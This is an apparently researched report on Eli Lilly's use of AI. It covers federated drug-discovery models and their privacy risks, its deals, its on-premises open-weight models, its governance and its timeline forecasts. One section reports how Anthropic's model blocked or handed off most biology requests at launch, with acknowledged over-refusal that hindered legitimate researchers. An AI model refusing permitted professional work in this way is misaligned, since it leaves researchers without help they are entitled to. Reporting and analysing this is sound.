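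The simplest attack is membership inference, in which an attacker picks a molecule and works out whether a company trained on it. Oldenhof and colleagues report that this succeeds more than 90% of the time when the attacker can see one company's update. They rate the possible harm as severe, because knowing that a rival has a certain compound may reveal the rival's business strategy.

The attack is much more useful to a rival checking one well-founded suspicion than to one searching a long list of candidates. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, both for molecules that a company used and for those it did not. If an attacker checks 1,000 candidates, of which the company used ten, the attack will correctly flag nine and wrongly flag 99.

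The main defence is secure aggregation, which lets the server add up the updates without access to any individual update. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. In the example above, suppose A and B agree on 5, A and C on 3, and B and C on 2.

| Firm | Weighted update | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
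|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | +5, +3 | 8.02 |
| B | 0.12 | −5, +2 | −2.88 |
| C | 0.06 | −3, −2 | −4.94 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The server gets the correct total but cannot learn anything from the separate entries. MELLODDY added one more number, which all the drugmakers knew but the server did not, so that the server could not read the total either.

The participants see the total, and one of them can use it to discover that somebody trained on a particular molecule, but not who, as long as the membership stays the same. When a company joins or leaves, the others can compare the totals before and after and attribute the difference to that company. MELLODDY required all ten partners to stay connected during training, and Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts that let companies join or leave only in groups. Keeping the membership fixed is harder for TuneLab, which adds small companies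 over time, though Lilly could admit them in batches.

Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee, because participants add enough random noise to hide the effect of any single molecule. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn, and in MELLODDY it made the predictions unacceptably inaccurate. The trade-off should be worse for a startup, because one molecule among a thousand is harder to hide than one among a million.

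Lilly also risks having its models copied. A user who can get unlimited predictions from a model can train a copy on them, a technique called model extraction. A biotech that runs Lilly's models on its own machines is well placed to do this, so Lilly presumably relies partly on contracts and careful choice of partners. FLARE supports several technical defences, but Lilly does not appear to have said which ones TuneLab uses.

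### When companies' chemistry differs

Averaging works best when the participants' data are similar. Suppose one company makes ordinary small molecules and training on its data raises a parameter by 0.4, while another makes much larger ones and training on its data lowers the same parameter by 0.4. If they have equal amounts of data, the average change is zero and the shared model learns nothing from either. Such conflicts are likely in TuneLab because one of its first users, Circle Pharma, develops macrocycles, which are drugs built around a large ring of atoms.

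Laboratory tests also differ between companies. Two companies may both measure toxicity to liver cells but use different cells, doses and exposure times, so the same molecule gets different results. MELLODDY treated more than 40,000 tests as separate tasks instead of merging them, and divided each model into a "trunk" and a "head". All the companies trained the trunk together, and it learned a general description of molecules. Each company kept its own head, which turned that description into predictions for its own tests. The private heads also prevented partners from learning which targets the others were working on.

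This arrangement only partly solves the problem. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* points out that federated learning does not remove differences in terminology, test design or the make-up of each company's data.

A shared model is also hard to evaluate. Developers normally hold back some molecules to test it, but if one company trains on a near copy of a molecule that another has held back, the test becomes too easy and the model scores too high. Preventing this completely would require comparing all the companies' molecules, but even the fact that two companies have similar structures is sensitive, according to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*. MELLODDY's partners instead each ran the same sorting program on their own premises to decide which molecules to hold back.

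Unusual chemistry is also what a large company has most reason to want. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* describes wide coverage of chemistry as one of the most important factors in a model's usefulness. Because Lilly's own records have gaps, a thousand unusual molecules from a startup may be worth more to it than another thousand familiar ones.

### How much federated training has helped

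MELLODDY is still the industry's best evidence on training models jointly. Its ten partners contributed about 20 million compounds and 100 million measurements for the main tasks, plus about two billion cruder measurements. All ten ended up with better models than they could train alone. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the shared models were typically 4% better at telling active molecules from inactive ones and 2% better at estimating numerical values.

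Those percentages measure how much of the gap to a perfect score the shared model closed, so the scores themselves rose by less. The cancer review gives the companies' starting scores as 0.6 to 0.8 for the first task, where 1 is perfect. A company that started at 0.70 would have gained 4% of the remaining 0.30, or 0.012, for a new score of about 0.71. For numerical values, the starting scores were 0.3 to 0.4, and a company at 0.35 would have reached about 0.36.

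The range of molecules for which the models gave confident predictions grew more, by 10% according to Oldenhof and colleagues and 12% according to the review. Accuracy improved more than average in tests of toxicity and of how the body handles a drug, which are TuneLab's main subjects. Computing for the final year cost about $1.2 million, a small amount for ten large drugmakers to split, even for a small improvement.

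Companies that contributed little data benefited more than those that contributed a lot, though. "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, told Amsen (2026) in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. Secure aggregation makes this hard to correct because it hides what each company contributed, so nobody can reward them for it.

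MELLODDY's figures probably understate what TuneLab can do for a startup. The ten drugmakers already had large collections, so their own models were hard to beat. A company with 500 molecules can barely train a useful toxicity model, and almost any model based on Lilly's data should do better. But that improvement would come from Lilly's past experiments, and Lilly could provide it just by handing out the models. Federated training matters mainly for what Lilly gets back, and Buchanan's observation is discouraging on that point because Lilly is the one contributing a lot.

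Aliza Apple, who heads TuneLab, told Amsen that improving the models is "the entire premise of the project." Lilly does not appear to have published measurements of how much they have improved, though at launch it predicted that more than 90% of participants would benefit.

A convincing test would need to compare three models' predictions for the same new molecules from a biotech: the biotech's own model, Lilly's model before any outside training, and the shared model. Comparing the first two would show how much Lilly's data help a small company, and comparing the last two would show what federated learning adds.

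Five drugmakers are running a pilot called FAITE, which applies federated learning to antibodies and other biologic drugs. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, wonders whether companies would do better to produce new data together and publish them. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium, which is producing and publishing data on how proteins interact with small molecules. If it succeeds, every developer will have better data on binding. TuneLab would lose little of its value, because most of that value is in ADMET, where public data would still be scarce.

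### From a dozen startups to about 50

About a dozen startups, including Firefly Bio and Superluminal Medicines, had joined TuneLab when it launched, according to Buntz. Circle Pharma and insitro announced their participation at the same time. Circle uses the models in its cancer research, while insitro mainly contributes expertise in building them. Insitro's chief executive, Daphne Koller, said in Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform* that the company was "excited to again partner with Lilly".

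More than 600 companies applied, and Lilly had accepted about 50 by April 2026. It interviews applicants to judge how rigorous their science is and whether the models suit their needs. This screening protects the shared models from bad data, but it may also exclude some of the inexperienced companies that need help most.

In January 2026 Lilly arranged to reach many more companies through software their scientists already use. Benchling (2026), whose software records and organises lab work, agreed to offer TuneLab to its more than 1,300 biotech customers. Customers would be able to run Lilly's antibody and small-molecule models inside Benchling and share data back for training, starting "later this year". A day later, Revvity (2026) announced that it would make the models available in its Signals software, with funding for participating biotechs. Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA,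 has since become a partner, according to Insider Monkey's *Twist Bioscience (TWST) Expands AI Drug Discovery Exposure With Lilly TuneLab Partnership*.

The 1,300 companies are those that could be offered TuneLab through Benchling, and they have to opt in. Benchling found that fewer than a quarter of emerging biotechs interested in AI take part in data-sharing consortia. Its customers also include Merck, Moderna and Sanofi, which may hesitate to improve a competitor's models. The latest public count of companies that Lilly has accepted is about 50, from April 2026, and it is unclear how many had joined through Benchling or Revvity by December.

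Growth on that scale would also change how TuneLab works. Lilly can interview a few dozen companies about their methods, but it could hardly interview a thousand. It would have to check the data automatically or let most users run the models without contributing to them.

### An equaliser with strings attached

Lilly's chief scientific officer, Daniel Skovronsky, called TuneLab an "equalizer" that gives smaller companies some of the AI that Lilly's own scientists use. The argument is strong with regard to data, since no startup could test hundreds of thousands of molecules itself. A startup that learns early that its preferred compound will probably damage the liver can save months of work and some of its investors' money.

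The lack of intellectual property claims matters too. A biotech can use Lilly's predictions to improve a drug and then sell it to Pfizer.

Drug Discovery News cautions that if enough companies use TuneLab, it could become the standard way to judge early drug candidates, which would give Lilly influence over research across the industry and tie small companies more closely to Lilly. For instance, investors might start asking for TuneLab scores before funding a company. The FDA is also trying to reduce animal testing with methods that include AI models, and biotechs would find it hard to ignore any model that regulators came to trust.

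If one model became a common standard, its mistakes would spread to every company that relied on it. If only one company relies on a model that wrongly rates some type of molecule as toxic, that company may drop a good drug, but its competitors will carry on. If they all rely on the same model, they may all stop studying that type of molecule, and none of them would produce the data that could reveal the error.

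Another concern is that Lilly gets an early look at companies it may want to buy or license drugs from. Federated learning hides a biotech's molecules from Lilly, but Lilly still learns whatever the biotech's scientists tell it in an interview. Lilly has received applications from more than 600 companies and can assess many of them before they publish anything.

TuneLab is also part of Catalyze360, a set of services that includes Lilly's venture fund, its shared laboratories and ExploR&D, which helps biotechs develop drugs. Thomas Hopkins, the head of ExploR&D, told PharmaVoice that it has signed more than 90 collaborations with over 65 companies. In an earlier case, Lilly licensed a drug it had discovered to a small company, Arteaus Therapeutics, and later took it back for clinical development. A biotech that accepts free models may be entering a similar relationship with Lilly.

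No deal that began with a company's use of TuneLab appears to be public so far. The closest example is Superluminal, which uses TuneLab and has a separate agreement with Lilly worth up to $1.3 billion. But the companies signed that agreement on 14 August 2025, 26 days before TuneLab's public launch, so it probably didn't result from Superluminal's use of the platform.

Early attention from Lilly isn't necessarily bad for a startup, since many are founded in the hope of a large partner. The trade looks good for a company that uses the predictions as a first screen and keeps testing its own molecules, but worse for one that stops testing, because Lilly could later charge for the models or withdraw them. Fuchs gave a similar reason for running language models on Lilly's own computers.

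### What Lilly has bought

Lilly also buys from small companies. In most of these deals, it pays an AI company to discover drugs, with some of the money upfront and the rest, known as milestones, only if the drugs make progress. The table lists the main deals of 2025 and 2026, ordered by the most that Lilly could pay.

| Company | Announced | Maximum value | What it works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insilico Medicine | 2026 | about $2.75bn | Drug discovery with generative AI |
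| Profluent | April 2026 | $2.25bn, plus an upfront payment | Proteins for genetic medicine |
| Superluminal Medicines | August 2025 | $1.3bn | Drugs for obesity, heart and metabolic disease |
| Biolojic Design | December 2026 | over $1bn | Antibodies with several targets |
| XtalPi | November 2025 | $345m | Antibodies with two targets |
| Chai Discovery | – | no public price | Software for designing molecules |

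The largest deal, according to PharmaVoice, is with Insilico, which designs small molecules with AI and takes some of them into trials itself. A partner like Insilico adds people and projects, but probably not a skill Lilly lacks, since Lilly has its own models for small molecules and more data to train them on than almost anyone. If only about one in 24 projects that start with a target produces a drug, running more of them at once is a reasonable way to spend money.

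Profluent more clearly offers something Lilly lacks. It trains language models on protein sequences and uses them to design new proteins, such as those that edit genes. Lilly's decades of tests on small molecules are little help with this work. The agreement covers several programmes for diseases that lack good treatments (Barbarino, 2026, *Eli Lilly Inks $2.25B AI Genetics Research Pact With Profluent*).

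Biolojic uses AI to design antibodies in which each arm can bind either of two targets. A normal antibody is shaped like a Y, with two identical arms that bind the same target. Drugmakers can build antibodies that bind two different targets, but they often have to join mismatched parts, which makes manufacturing harder. Biolojic instead redesigns the tips of the arms, and the antibody keeps its ordinary symmetrical shape.

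*Lilly arms itself with multibodies via $1B pact* (Taylor, 2026) confirms the agreement and notes that the companies had worked together before. Their 2021 deal concerned diabetes and was worth up to $121 million, according to *礼来密集布局AI制药领域，是真创新还是在炒概念？* (理财随手记, 2026), a column on the Chinese site Sina. Lilly's return suggests it thinks well of Biolojic's technology. Two of Biolojic's own antibodies have also reached human trials. XtalPi's deal also concerns antibodies with two targets, so Lilly is evidently trying more than one route to the same kind of drug.

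Chai is different because it sells software and develops no drugs. It was two years old when it raised $400 million at a $3.8 billion valuation in July 2026, according to DeepTech深科技's *前OpenAI员工闯入制药圈，创办只做软件不建管线的轻资产AI公司* (2026). Chai wants to build design software for molecules, similar to the computer-aided design programs that engineers use. A drugmaker can use such a supplier without worrying that it will develop a competing drug, but the supplier can sell the same software to the drugmaker's rivals.

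These purchases fit Fuchs's rule fairly well. Three of the six companies design antibodies, where Lilly's records of small molecules give it no special advantage. But the rule is hard to break, because almost any purchase can be said to accelerate something. General-purpose models may also soon let Lilly do more of this work itself instead of buying it. Anthropic's Claude has already designed working proteins using specialist programs that anyone can download.

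### How much of the money is real

The five published maximums add up to about $7.6 billion, but Lilly will probably never pay most of it. The industry calls such sums "biobucks" because everything beyond the upfront payment depends on successes that may not come.

Upfront payments in AI drug deals have generally been between $20 million and $65 million since 2025, and sometimes higher, according to 理财随手记. The column gives no source for this range, but Roche's $55 million upfront payment to Manifold Bio falls within it. If Lilly had paid $65 million upfront in each of the five deals, the total would be $325 million, or about 4% of their combined published maximums.

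The milestone payments also have value, which can be roughly estimated from the failure rates of drug development. An imaginary deal for one drug about to start preclinical tests might include $1 billion in milestones. The chances below combine Sertkaya and colleagues' rate for the preclinical stage with Norstella's for the clinical stages, with the assumption that half of approved drugs meet their sales targets.

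| Event | Payment | Chance of getting there | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of phase 1 | $10m | 68% | $6.8m |
| Start of phase 2 | $40m | 32% | $12.8m |
| Start of phase 3 | $150m | 8.9% | $13.4m |
| Approval | $300m | 4.5% | $13.6m |
| Sales targets | $500m | 2.3% | $11.3m |
| Total | $1,000m | – | $57.9m |

The billion-dollar promise is worth about $58 million on average, before discounting for the ten years or more that the AI company may have to wait. If the partners still have to find the drug, the average falls to about $30 million, because about half of such efforts get from a target to a candidate in Paul and colleagues' 2010 model. An upfront payment of $50 million would then be worth more than the promised billion. Real contracts divide the money differently and often cover several drugs, but the late payments are usually the largest and the least likely.

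This structure suits Lilly, which pays the large sums only for drugs that are succeeding. It also suits the AI company, which can point to a deal worth billions when it next raises money. The upfront payment is therefore a better guide than the deal's total value to how much confidence Lilly has in a partner's technology.

Measured by upfront payments, the AI deals are small for Lilly. The Business Index's *Dave Ricks Is Spending $18 Billion to Save Eli Lilly* (2026) reports that Mounjaro and Zepbound bring in 62% of the company's revenue, and that Ricks is spending $18 billion on deals of all kinds to prepare for the loss of their patents. Five upfront payments of $65 million each would be less than 2% of that $18 billion.

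## Language models, agents and oversight across the company

Lilly buys drug programmes and design software from AI companies, but it has been trying to depend less on those that sell general-purpose language models. As part of that effort, it runs open-weight models on LillyPod and offers them unmetered to the whole company, a service Fuchs announced on LinkedIn in June 2026. Buntz reported that Fuchs said Lilly was the first drugmaker to run Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on its own premises. Nvidia had released the model on 4 June, so Lilly had it working within about three weeks.

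### How one unit serves many users

Nemotron is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters belong to small networks called experts, and the model uses only a few experts for each token. According to NVIDIA (2026), 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters are active at a time. The GPUs still have to hold all 550 billion in memory because the model may use different experts for the next token.

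In FP4, the model takes up about a seventh of the memory of one eight-GPU unit. Most of the rest can hold the working records of users' open conversations, which grow with each token. A 16-bit version would leave only about 60% as much room for these records. According to Nvidia, the model needs at least four B300 chips, so one unit can also run two separate copies.

FP4 also makes the model faster. To write a token for a single user, the chips read the active parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. FP4 cuts that reading from 110 gigabytes to about 31. The saving is harder to calculate with many users because their conversations use different experts, but one read can serve several people.

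Nvidia trained most of the model in FP4 from the start and kept some layers at higher precision. Its own tests show little loss compared with the 16-bit version:

| Test | 16-bit score | FP4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| Working through a command line (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Finding obscure facts online (BrowseComp) | 44.4 | 41.4 |
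| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| Using texts of a million tokens (RULER) | 94.7 | 94.0 |

The losses are largest on long tasks with many steps, the kind people give to agents. Factual reliability also drops slightly. On OmniScience, a knowledge test that lets a model decline to answer, the FP4 version would get about 246 of 1,000 questions right and 185 wrong, and decline the rest. The 16-bit version would get about 241 right and 162 wrong. Scientists who use either version as a reference will need to check its answers.

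Removing token limits matters most for agents. A short question and its answer may use 1,500 tokens, while an agent that takes 50 steps, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 500 at each, uses just over a million. Software can avoid some of the repeated reading, but the agent would still use up a metered allowance far faster than the question would.

A faster model can handle more of these jobs on the same number of GPUs. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron has similar accuracy to two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, but processes 5.9 and 4.8 times as much text, respectively, in the same time. It processes only 1.6 times as much as a third, Qwen 3.5. These are the seller's own figures for jobs with very long answers, so the gap may differ in ordinary office use.

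### "Controlling our own destiny"

In his June post, Fuchs objected to private companies setting the limits of drug research. He named no company in the passages Buntz quotes, but the timing suggests he meant Anthropic.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It automatically passed certain biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes an immediate backlash from AI researchers. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's warning that users might see more false positives while it refined its filters.

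Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable and its sister model, Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reported that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and that OpenAI was facing a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic restored global access to Fable on 1 July, Fortune (2026) reported. Fuchs's post therefore appeared while the restrictions were in force. The most drastic of them came from a government rather than a company, and an open-weight model protects Lilly from restrictions by either.

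Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because its tests showed that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmful and useful requests can look alike. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic parts of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A skilled attacker can pass off dangerous work as such research. Anthropic said building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

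The August update cut biology-related handovers by about 85%. If the new filter still catches what it should, most of the earlier handovers were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. But Fable still handed over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". In late August, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on an access programme for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants.

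OpenAI has a similar policy. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it offers selected institutions a less restricted service after checking their biosafety and security, and it acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. In April it launched its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, with access controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Interviews for *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also suggest that safeguards often hinder well-meant work.

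Fuchs has a good case for Lilly. Drugmakers do a lot of toxicology and molecular design, so a filter on those subjects blocks their chemists as well as attackers. The case for no limits is much weaker. Lilly is a known company with regulated laboratories, which is a reason to give it verified access, but most people who can download an open-weight model haven't been vetted that way. Lilly also needs limits internally, because an employee or intruder could misuse an unrestricted model. When it runs its own models, Lilly becomes responsible for setting those limits instead of its suppliers.

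Lilly also gives up some capability for its independence. Nvidia describes Nemotron as level with other leading open-weight models, and in late 2026 the best of those still trail the best closed models by some months. The gap hardly matters for summarising a meeting, but it matters more in biology, where closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI have produced working proteins and where those companies' restrictions are tightest. For a company without special access, though, the realistic alternative to Nemotron in June was Opus with a filter rather than unfiltered Fable.

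A stronger argument for independence came four months after the post, when Anthropic reported in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) that it had begun discovering drugs itself, including for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Drugmakers that use Claude for their most secret projects now have a supplier that has its own drug programmes, and they must rely on contracts to restrict what it does with their data.

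Nvidia also gains from the argument for open models, because it sells the chips that companies need to run such models themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that in July Nvidia backed an open letter with about 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. The letter said that open models stop a few firms from controlling the technology and let more researchers find security flaws. Nvidia could stop releasing new versions of Nemotron, but Lilly could keep using the version it has or switch to another developer's model.

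Lilly's competitors have mostly chosen closed-model companies. Fierce Pharma's *BMS taps Anthropic's Claude for enterprise-wide AI adoption to speed R&D* reports that BMS chose Claude, Merck chose Google's Gemini in a deal worth up to $1 billion, and Novo Nordisk chose OpenAI. *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that Novo, Lilly's main rival in obesity drugs, later added Anthropic's research software, Claude Science. BMS is also one of six organisations in Anthropic's drug-development partnerships, and it has its own Nvidia machines, so a drugmaker can evidently own its computing hardware and still rent closed models.

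Lilly may do the same. Its 2024 agreement with OpenAI on drug-resistant microbes is public, but the company does not appear to have published a list of the outside language models its staff still use. Fuchs did not rule them out in his announcement.

### Factories, forecasts and trials

Rau told Fierce Pharma he thinks AI deserves its reputation in manufacturing, where Lilly uses it "all over the place". A camera system can take 70 or 80 pictures of an auto-injector in a fraction of a second, and software checks them for defects. Auto-injectors are the pen-like devices that deliver drugs such as Zepbound.

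Taking many pictures of each injector helps to catch cracks visible from only one side, but it also gives the software more chances to be wrong. If the software wrongly reported a defect in one picture in 10,000, and the errors were independent, it would reject about 0.75% of good injectors when using 75 pictures of each. Lilly can reduce these false rejections by requiring a defect to appear in several pictures, but this could miss some real defects. The company has not published its error rates or compared them with those of human inspectors.

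The company also uses digital twins, which are computer models of a production line that engineers keep up to date with readings from the real equipment. Engineers can test a new temperature or schedule on the twin without risking a real batch. Fuchs said on the Intercontinental Exchange podcast that twins help Lilly optimise processes "drastically" and that AI in manufacturing already brings "enormous" returns. R&D World reports that he has also spoken of self-driving forklifts and industrial robots.

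The best figure for a digital twin comes from an unnamed organisation that may not be Lilly. In its account of a panel with Fuchs and Google Cloud's Sweta Maniar in January 2026, McKinsey says the organisation used a twin to cut the drying time of a drug's active ingredient from 50 hours to 35, which produced millions of additional doses a month. The same dryer can handle 43% more batches at that speed, but a plant makes 43% more of the drug only if drying was the bottleneck and every other step can keep pace.

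Fuchs said an AI team forecasts finances for more than a thousand profit centres, as well as exchange rates. Rau said AI had greatly improved the balance between supply and demand. Errors in demand forecasts can leave patients without their medicine or Lilly with stock that may expire. Lilly does not appear to have published a comparison of the errors in its old and new forecasts for the same months, which could show the improvement. Sales of a new weight-loss drug are hard to predict from past data with any method.

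Lilly uses algorithms to help design clinical trials, choose sites and recruit patients, drawing on genomics, medical images and digital health data, according to IMD. Language models are suited to recruitment because many entry conditions, such as having already tried a certain drug without success, appear only in doctors' notes. A model can read thousands of records and suggest likely candidates for staff to check, but it may overlook patients who rarely see a doctor because their records have gaps. Lilly has not said how many more patients it finds this way.

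Lilly also uses generative AI to draft documents for regulators, including patient narratives, which describe what happened to individual trial participants, such as those who had serious side effects. Writers assemble these from laboratory results, visit notes and dosing records, and a large trial may need hundreds. A model can produce the first draft quickly, but a wrong date could make a side effect seem to have started before the patient took the drug. The time saved therefore depends on how long it takes to check each draft against the records. Fuchs also mentioned using generative AI to help answer the FDA's questions and plan sales visits to doctors. Lilly has chatbots for the public in LillyDirect, its service for patients.

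### The registry and the risk review

Fuchs said on the podcast that Lilly keeps an internal registry of all its AI projects, of which there are "hundreds and hundreds and hundreds". Depending on its risk, a project then goes to compliance, legal and cybersecurity staff for review. Lilly also considers the rules of each country where it plans to use a system, since a chatbot that is legal in Brazil may not be legal in Europe.

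Fuchs said that Lilly tests and tracks its models and records where its data came from. The source matters because patients in one trial may not have agreed to other uses of their records. If a laboratory later finds that an instrument gave false readings, the company also needs to know which models it trained on those readings. Fuchs said that Lilly has to run trials of any model whose use affects patients, such as one that measures a trial's outcome.

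Regulators take a similar risk-based approach. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asked companies to consider how much a model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. One example is a camera system that checks the fill level in vials of an injectable drug. An error could harm patients, but the model has less influence if the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. The same reasoning would apply to Lilly's auto-injectors.

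The FDA's draft does not cover drug discovery. It also excludes internal work, such as drafting a submission, that does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Much of Lilly's AI work therefore falls outside the guidance, and the company's own review is the main check on it. European regulators proposed a stricter rule for factories in July 2025. Their draft would keep language models out of critical manufacturing steps and allow only models that no longer change and always give the same output for the same input, a standard that an inspection camera can meet more easily than an agent can.

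In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published joint principles for AI in drug development. These include stating each model's purpose, documenting its data and monitoring it throughout its use. Lilly's procedures, as Fuchs describes them, fit these principles well. The rules are still developing, and GRIP, a compliance news service, reported around the launch of Claude Science that the FDA was refining its approach to computational predictions.

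Fuchs described the registry in 2025, before Lilly offered language models to all staff without limits. A registry works well for a project with an owner, a budget and a start date, but is less suited to an agent that an employee builds in an afternoon and shares with colleagues. Reviewers could soon have thousands of these agents to assess if each one needs an entry, but if they are all exempt, reviewers might never see some of the company's riskiest uses.

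Lilly does not appear to have said which rule it follows. It has not disclosed how many projects its reviewers have rejected, who has the final say, or whether agents can change production systems and clinical records without approval. It also has not explained what its internal models will refuse to do in biology, an important omission because Lilly objects to other companies' limits.

### Tasks, roles and curiosity

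Fuchs expects AI to "touch every job we have" at Lilly, but he said on the podcast that language models "will not replace roles, they will replace tasks." He thinks many fears about AI are overblown and says the models have no will of their own.

The distinction between tasks and roles offers employees less protection than it seems to. According to an estimate in the McKinsey account, agents could free up 25 to 40% of the time companies spend on routine tasks. If such tasks fill half of a team's week and agents save 40% of that time, the team gets back a fifth of its hours. Ten people could then do the work of twelve and a half, or eight could do the work of ten. In the second case every role still exists, but two people have lost their jobs. Fuchs talks about doing more with the staff Lilly has, which is plausible while the company grows at its current pace.

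McKinsey also reports that some unnamed leaders ask employees in annual reviews to identify a project they started with AI. This may persuade reluctant staff to try AI. Combined with free tokens, it could also encourage people to run agents just to have something to report.

Rau is less sure than Fuchs about where people will keep an advantage. He told Fierce Pharma that the models' progress made him wonder "how long we're going to be able to beat the machines." Fuchs replied that curiosity is "fundamentally human" and that people would use it to direct their "army" of agents.

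Experiments from 2026 give some support to both men. GPT-5.4 suggested an additive that surprised OpenAI's chemists and worked, so a model does not need curiosity to come up with something new. But people set the goal and picked the proposals to test. Reilly and colleagues found that models were poor at choosing the next experiment, so that job stays with scientists for now. Developers can train models for that skill, but Fuchs's claim about curiosity is much harder to test.

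## Results so far and how much AI can shorten drug development

Lilly does not appear to have said that AI designed any of its drugs in human trials. Its Innovation Day for investors in Boston on 7 December 2026 was an obvious chance to do so. The release for the event, *Lilly to showcase depth and breadth of clinical stage pipeline*, describes a growth strategy built on research, manufacturing and deals, and does not mention AI. Such a drug may still exist, since companies rarely explain how they found a molecule, but Lilly publicises its AI work heavily and would have good reason to announce one.

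The drugs behind Lilly's success predate its AI strategy under Fuchs. Tirzepatide was already earning billions when he arrived. In April 2026 the FDA approved orforglipron, a daily obesity pill sold as Foundayo. Patients on the highest dose lost an average of 12.4% of their weight in a phase 3 trial, according to DeepTech深科技. Lilly released new results for retatrutide, another obesity drug, on the day of the investor event. Orforglipron and retatrutide were both in phase 3 trials by 2023. Lilly expects up to four more obesity launches by 2030. Its drugs spend an average of just under seven years in clinical development, and at that pace a drug launched in 2030 would have entered trials in about 2023.

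It is too early to count any of this against the strategy. A molecule designed on Fuchs's first day in October 2024 would reach its first human trial in May 2027 if the nonclinical stage took the average 31 months. Lilly's only public evidence in drug discovery is still the one new fragment, on a molecule whose target the company has not named. For manufacturing and forecasting, Fuchs and Rau describe large gains but give no before-and-after figures.

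AI is also a small part of Lilly's spending. Lilly spent $13.3 billion on research and development in 2025, about a fifth of its revenue. The Nvidia laboratory costs no more than $200 million a year on average, which would be 1.5% of that spending even if Lilly paid for all of it. Ricks estimates that a new drug costs $3.5 billion to $4 billion, including failures, and that more than 60% of this goes to the late stages of development.

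### What Lilly's leaders and Anthropic's chief expect

Lilly's executives disagree somewhat about how much AI will shorten drug development, and they disagree much more with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The table lists their forecasts by date.

| Who and when | Forecast | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years | The clock starts once AI is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields |
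| Fuchs, 2025 | In about ten years, AI can generate drug candidates, validate them and move them into development | Larger specialised models |
| Fuchs, January 2026 | Nobody can accelerate a cancer or neurology trial | "The bottleneck is biology" |
| Rau, February 2026 | Lilly may cut the usual ten years to five | Faster enrolment and better manufacturing |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI could help cure most diseases in 5 to 10 years | – |
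| Ricks, October 2026 | AI cannot yet reliably predict how complex biological systems behave | People know only 10–15% of biology |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness disappear in under ten years | "If we do this right" |
| Ricks, November 2026 | Progress is "steady and incremental" | New drugs still need randomised trials in people |

Fuchs gave his ten-year forecast on the Intercontinental Exchange podcast. He ruled out the next two or three years, then said, "In 10 years, yes, maybe sooner, maybe later." That would be about 2035, and the forecast covers only getting candidates into development. At the industry's median pace, the first of those drugs would reach patients in about 2045.

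He hopes that by then companies will have plenty of targets and plenty of molecules that should bind to them. The remaining work would be "all development and manufacturing", where he thinks Lilly is strongest. Lilly therefore has a reason to want molecule design to become easy, even if its rivals benefit too.

Fuchs's January 2026 remark to Buntz about cancer and neurology trials seems to contradict the podcast, where he looked forward to running trials "much faster, much more effectively". The two statements are consistent if he was thinking of different parts of a trial. Software can help a company find patients and handle paperwork, but it cannot make a tumour grow back sooner or dementia develop faster, and researchers often have to wait for these changes to see whether a drug works.

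Rau hopes to save time in those other parts. He told Fierce Pharma that automating enrolment and improving manufacturing might halve the timeline, which is an ambitious target. In the same interview he called the idea that companies will soon discover medicines in three months "particularly damaging and destructive", and said hype threatened the research itself because it would leave everyone disappointed.

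Ricks thinks people would have to understand more than half of biology before AI could make reliable predictions about complex systems. That is three to five times as much as he believes they know now. He wants robotic laboratories to fill the gap by running experiments around the clock, and suggested that public bodies such as the US National Institutes of Health might be better placed than companies to pay for them.

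### How far a faster laboratory gets

A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much a whole process gains when only part of it speeds up:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speedup of the whole. Suppose a drug takes ten years, four of them before the first human trial, and AI makes those four years of work ten times faster. Then p is 0.4 and s is 10:

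S = 1 / (0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56

The total falls from ten years to 6.4. Instant discovery would save only another five months, because the six years after it remain. Lilly therefore can't reach Rau's five years unless it also saves time in the trials or the steps after them.

Patient recruitment is a place to look for time savings. According to Ricks, Lilly may spend about half its time in clinical development waiting for enough patients to join trials. In the six-year example, that would be three years of waiting and three years for everything else, including treatment, follow-up and the regulator's review.

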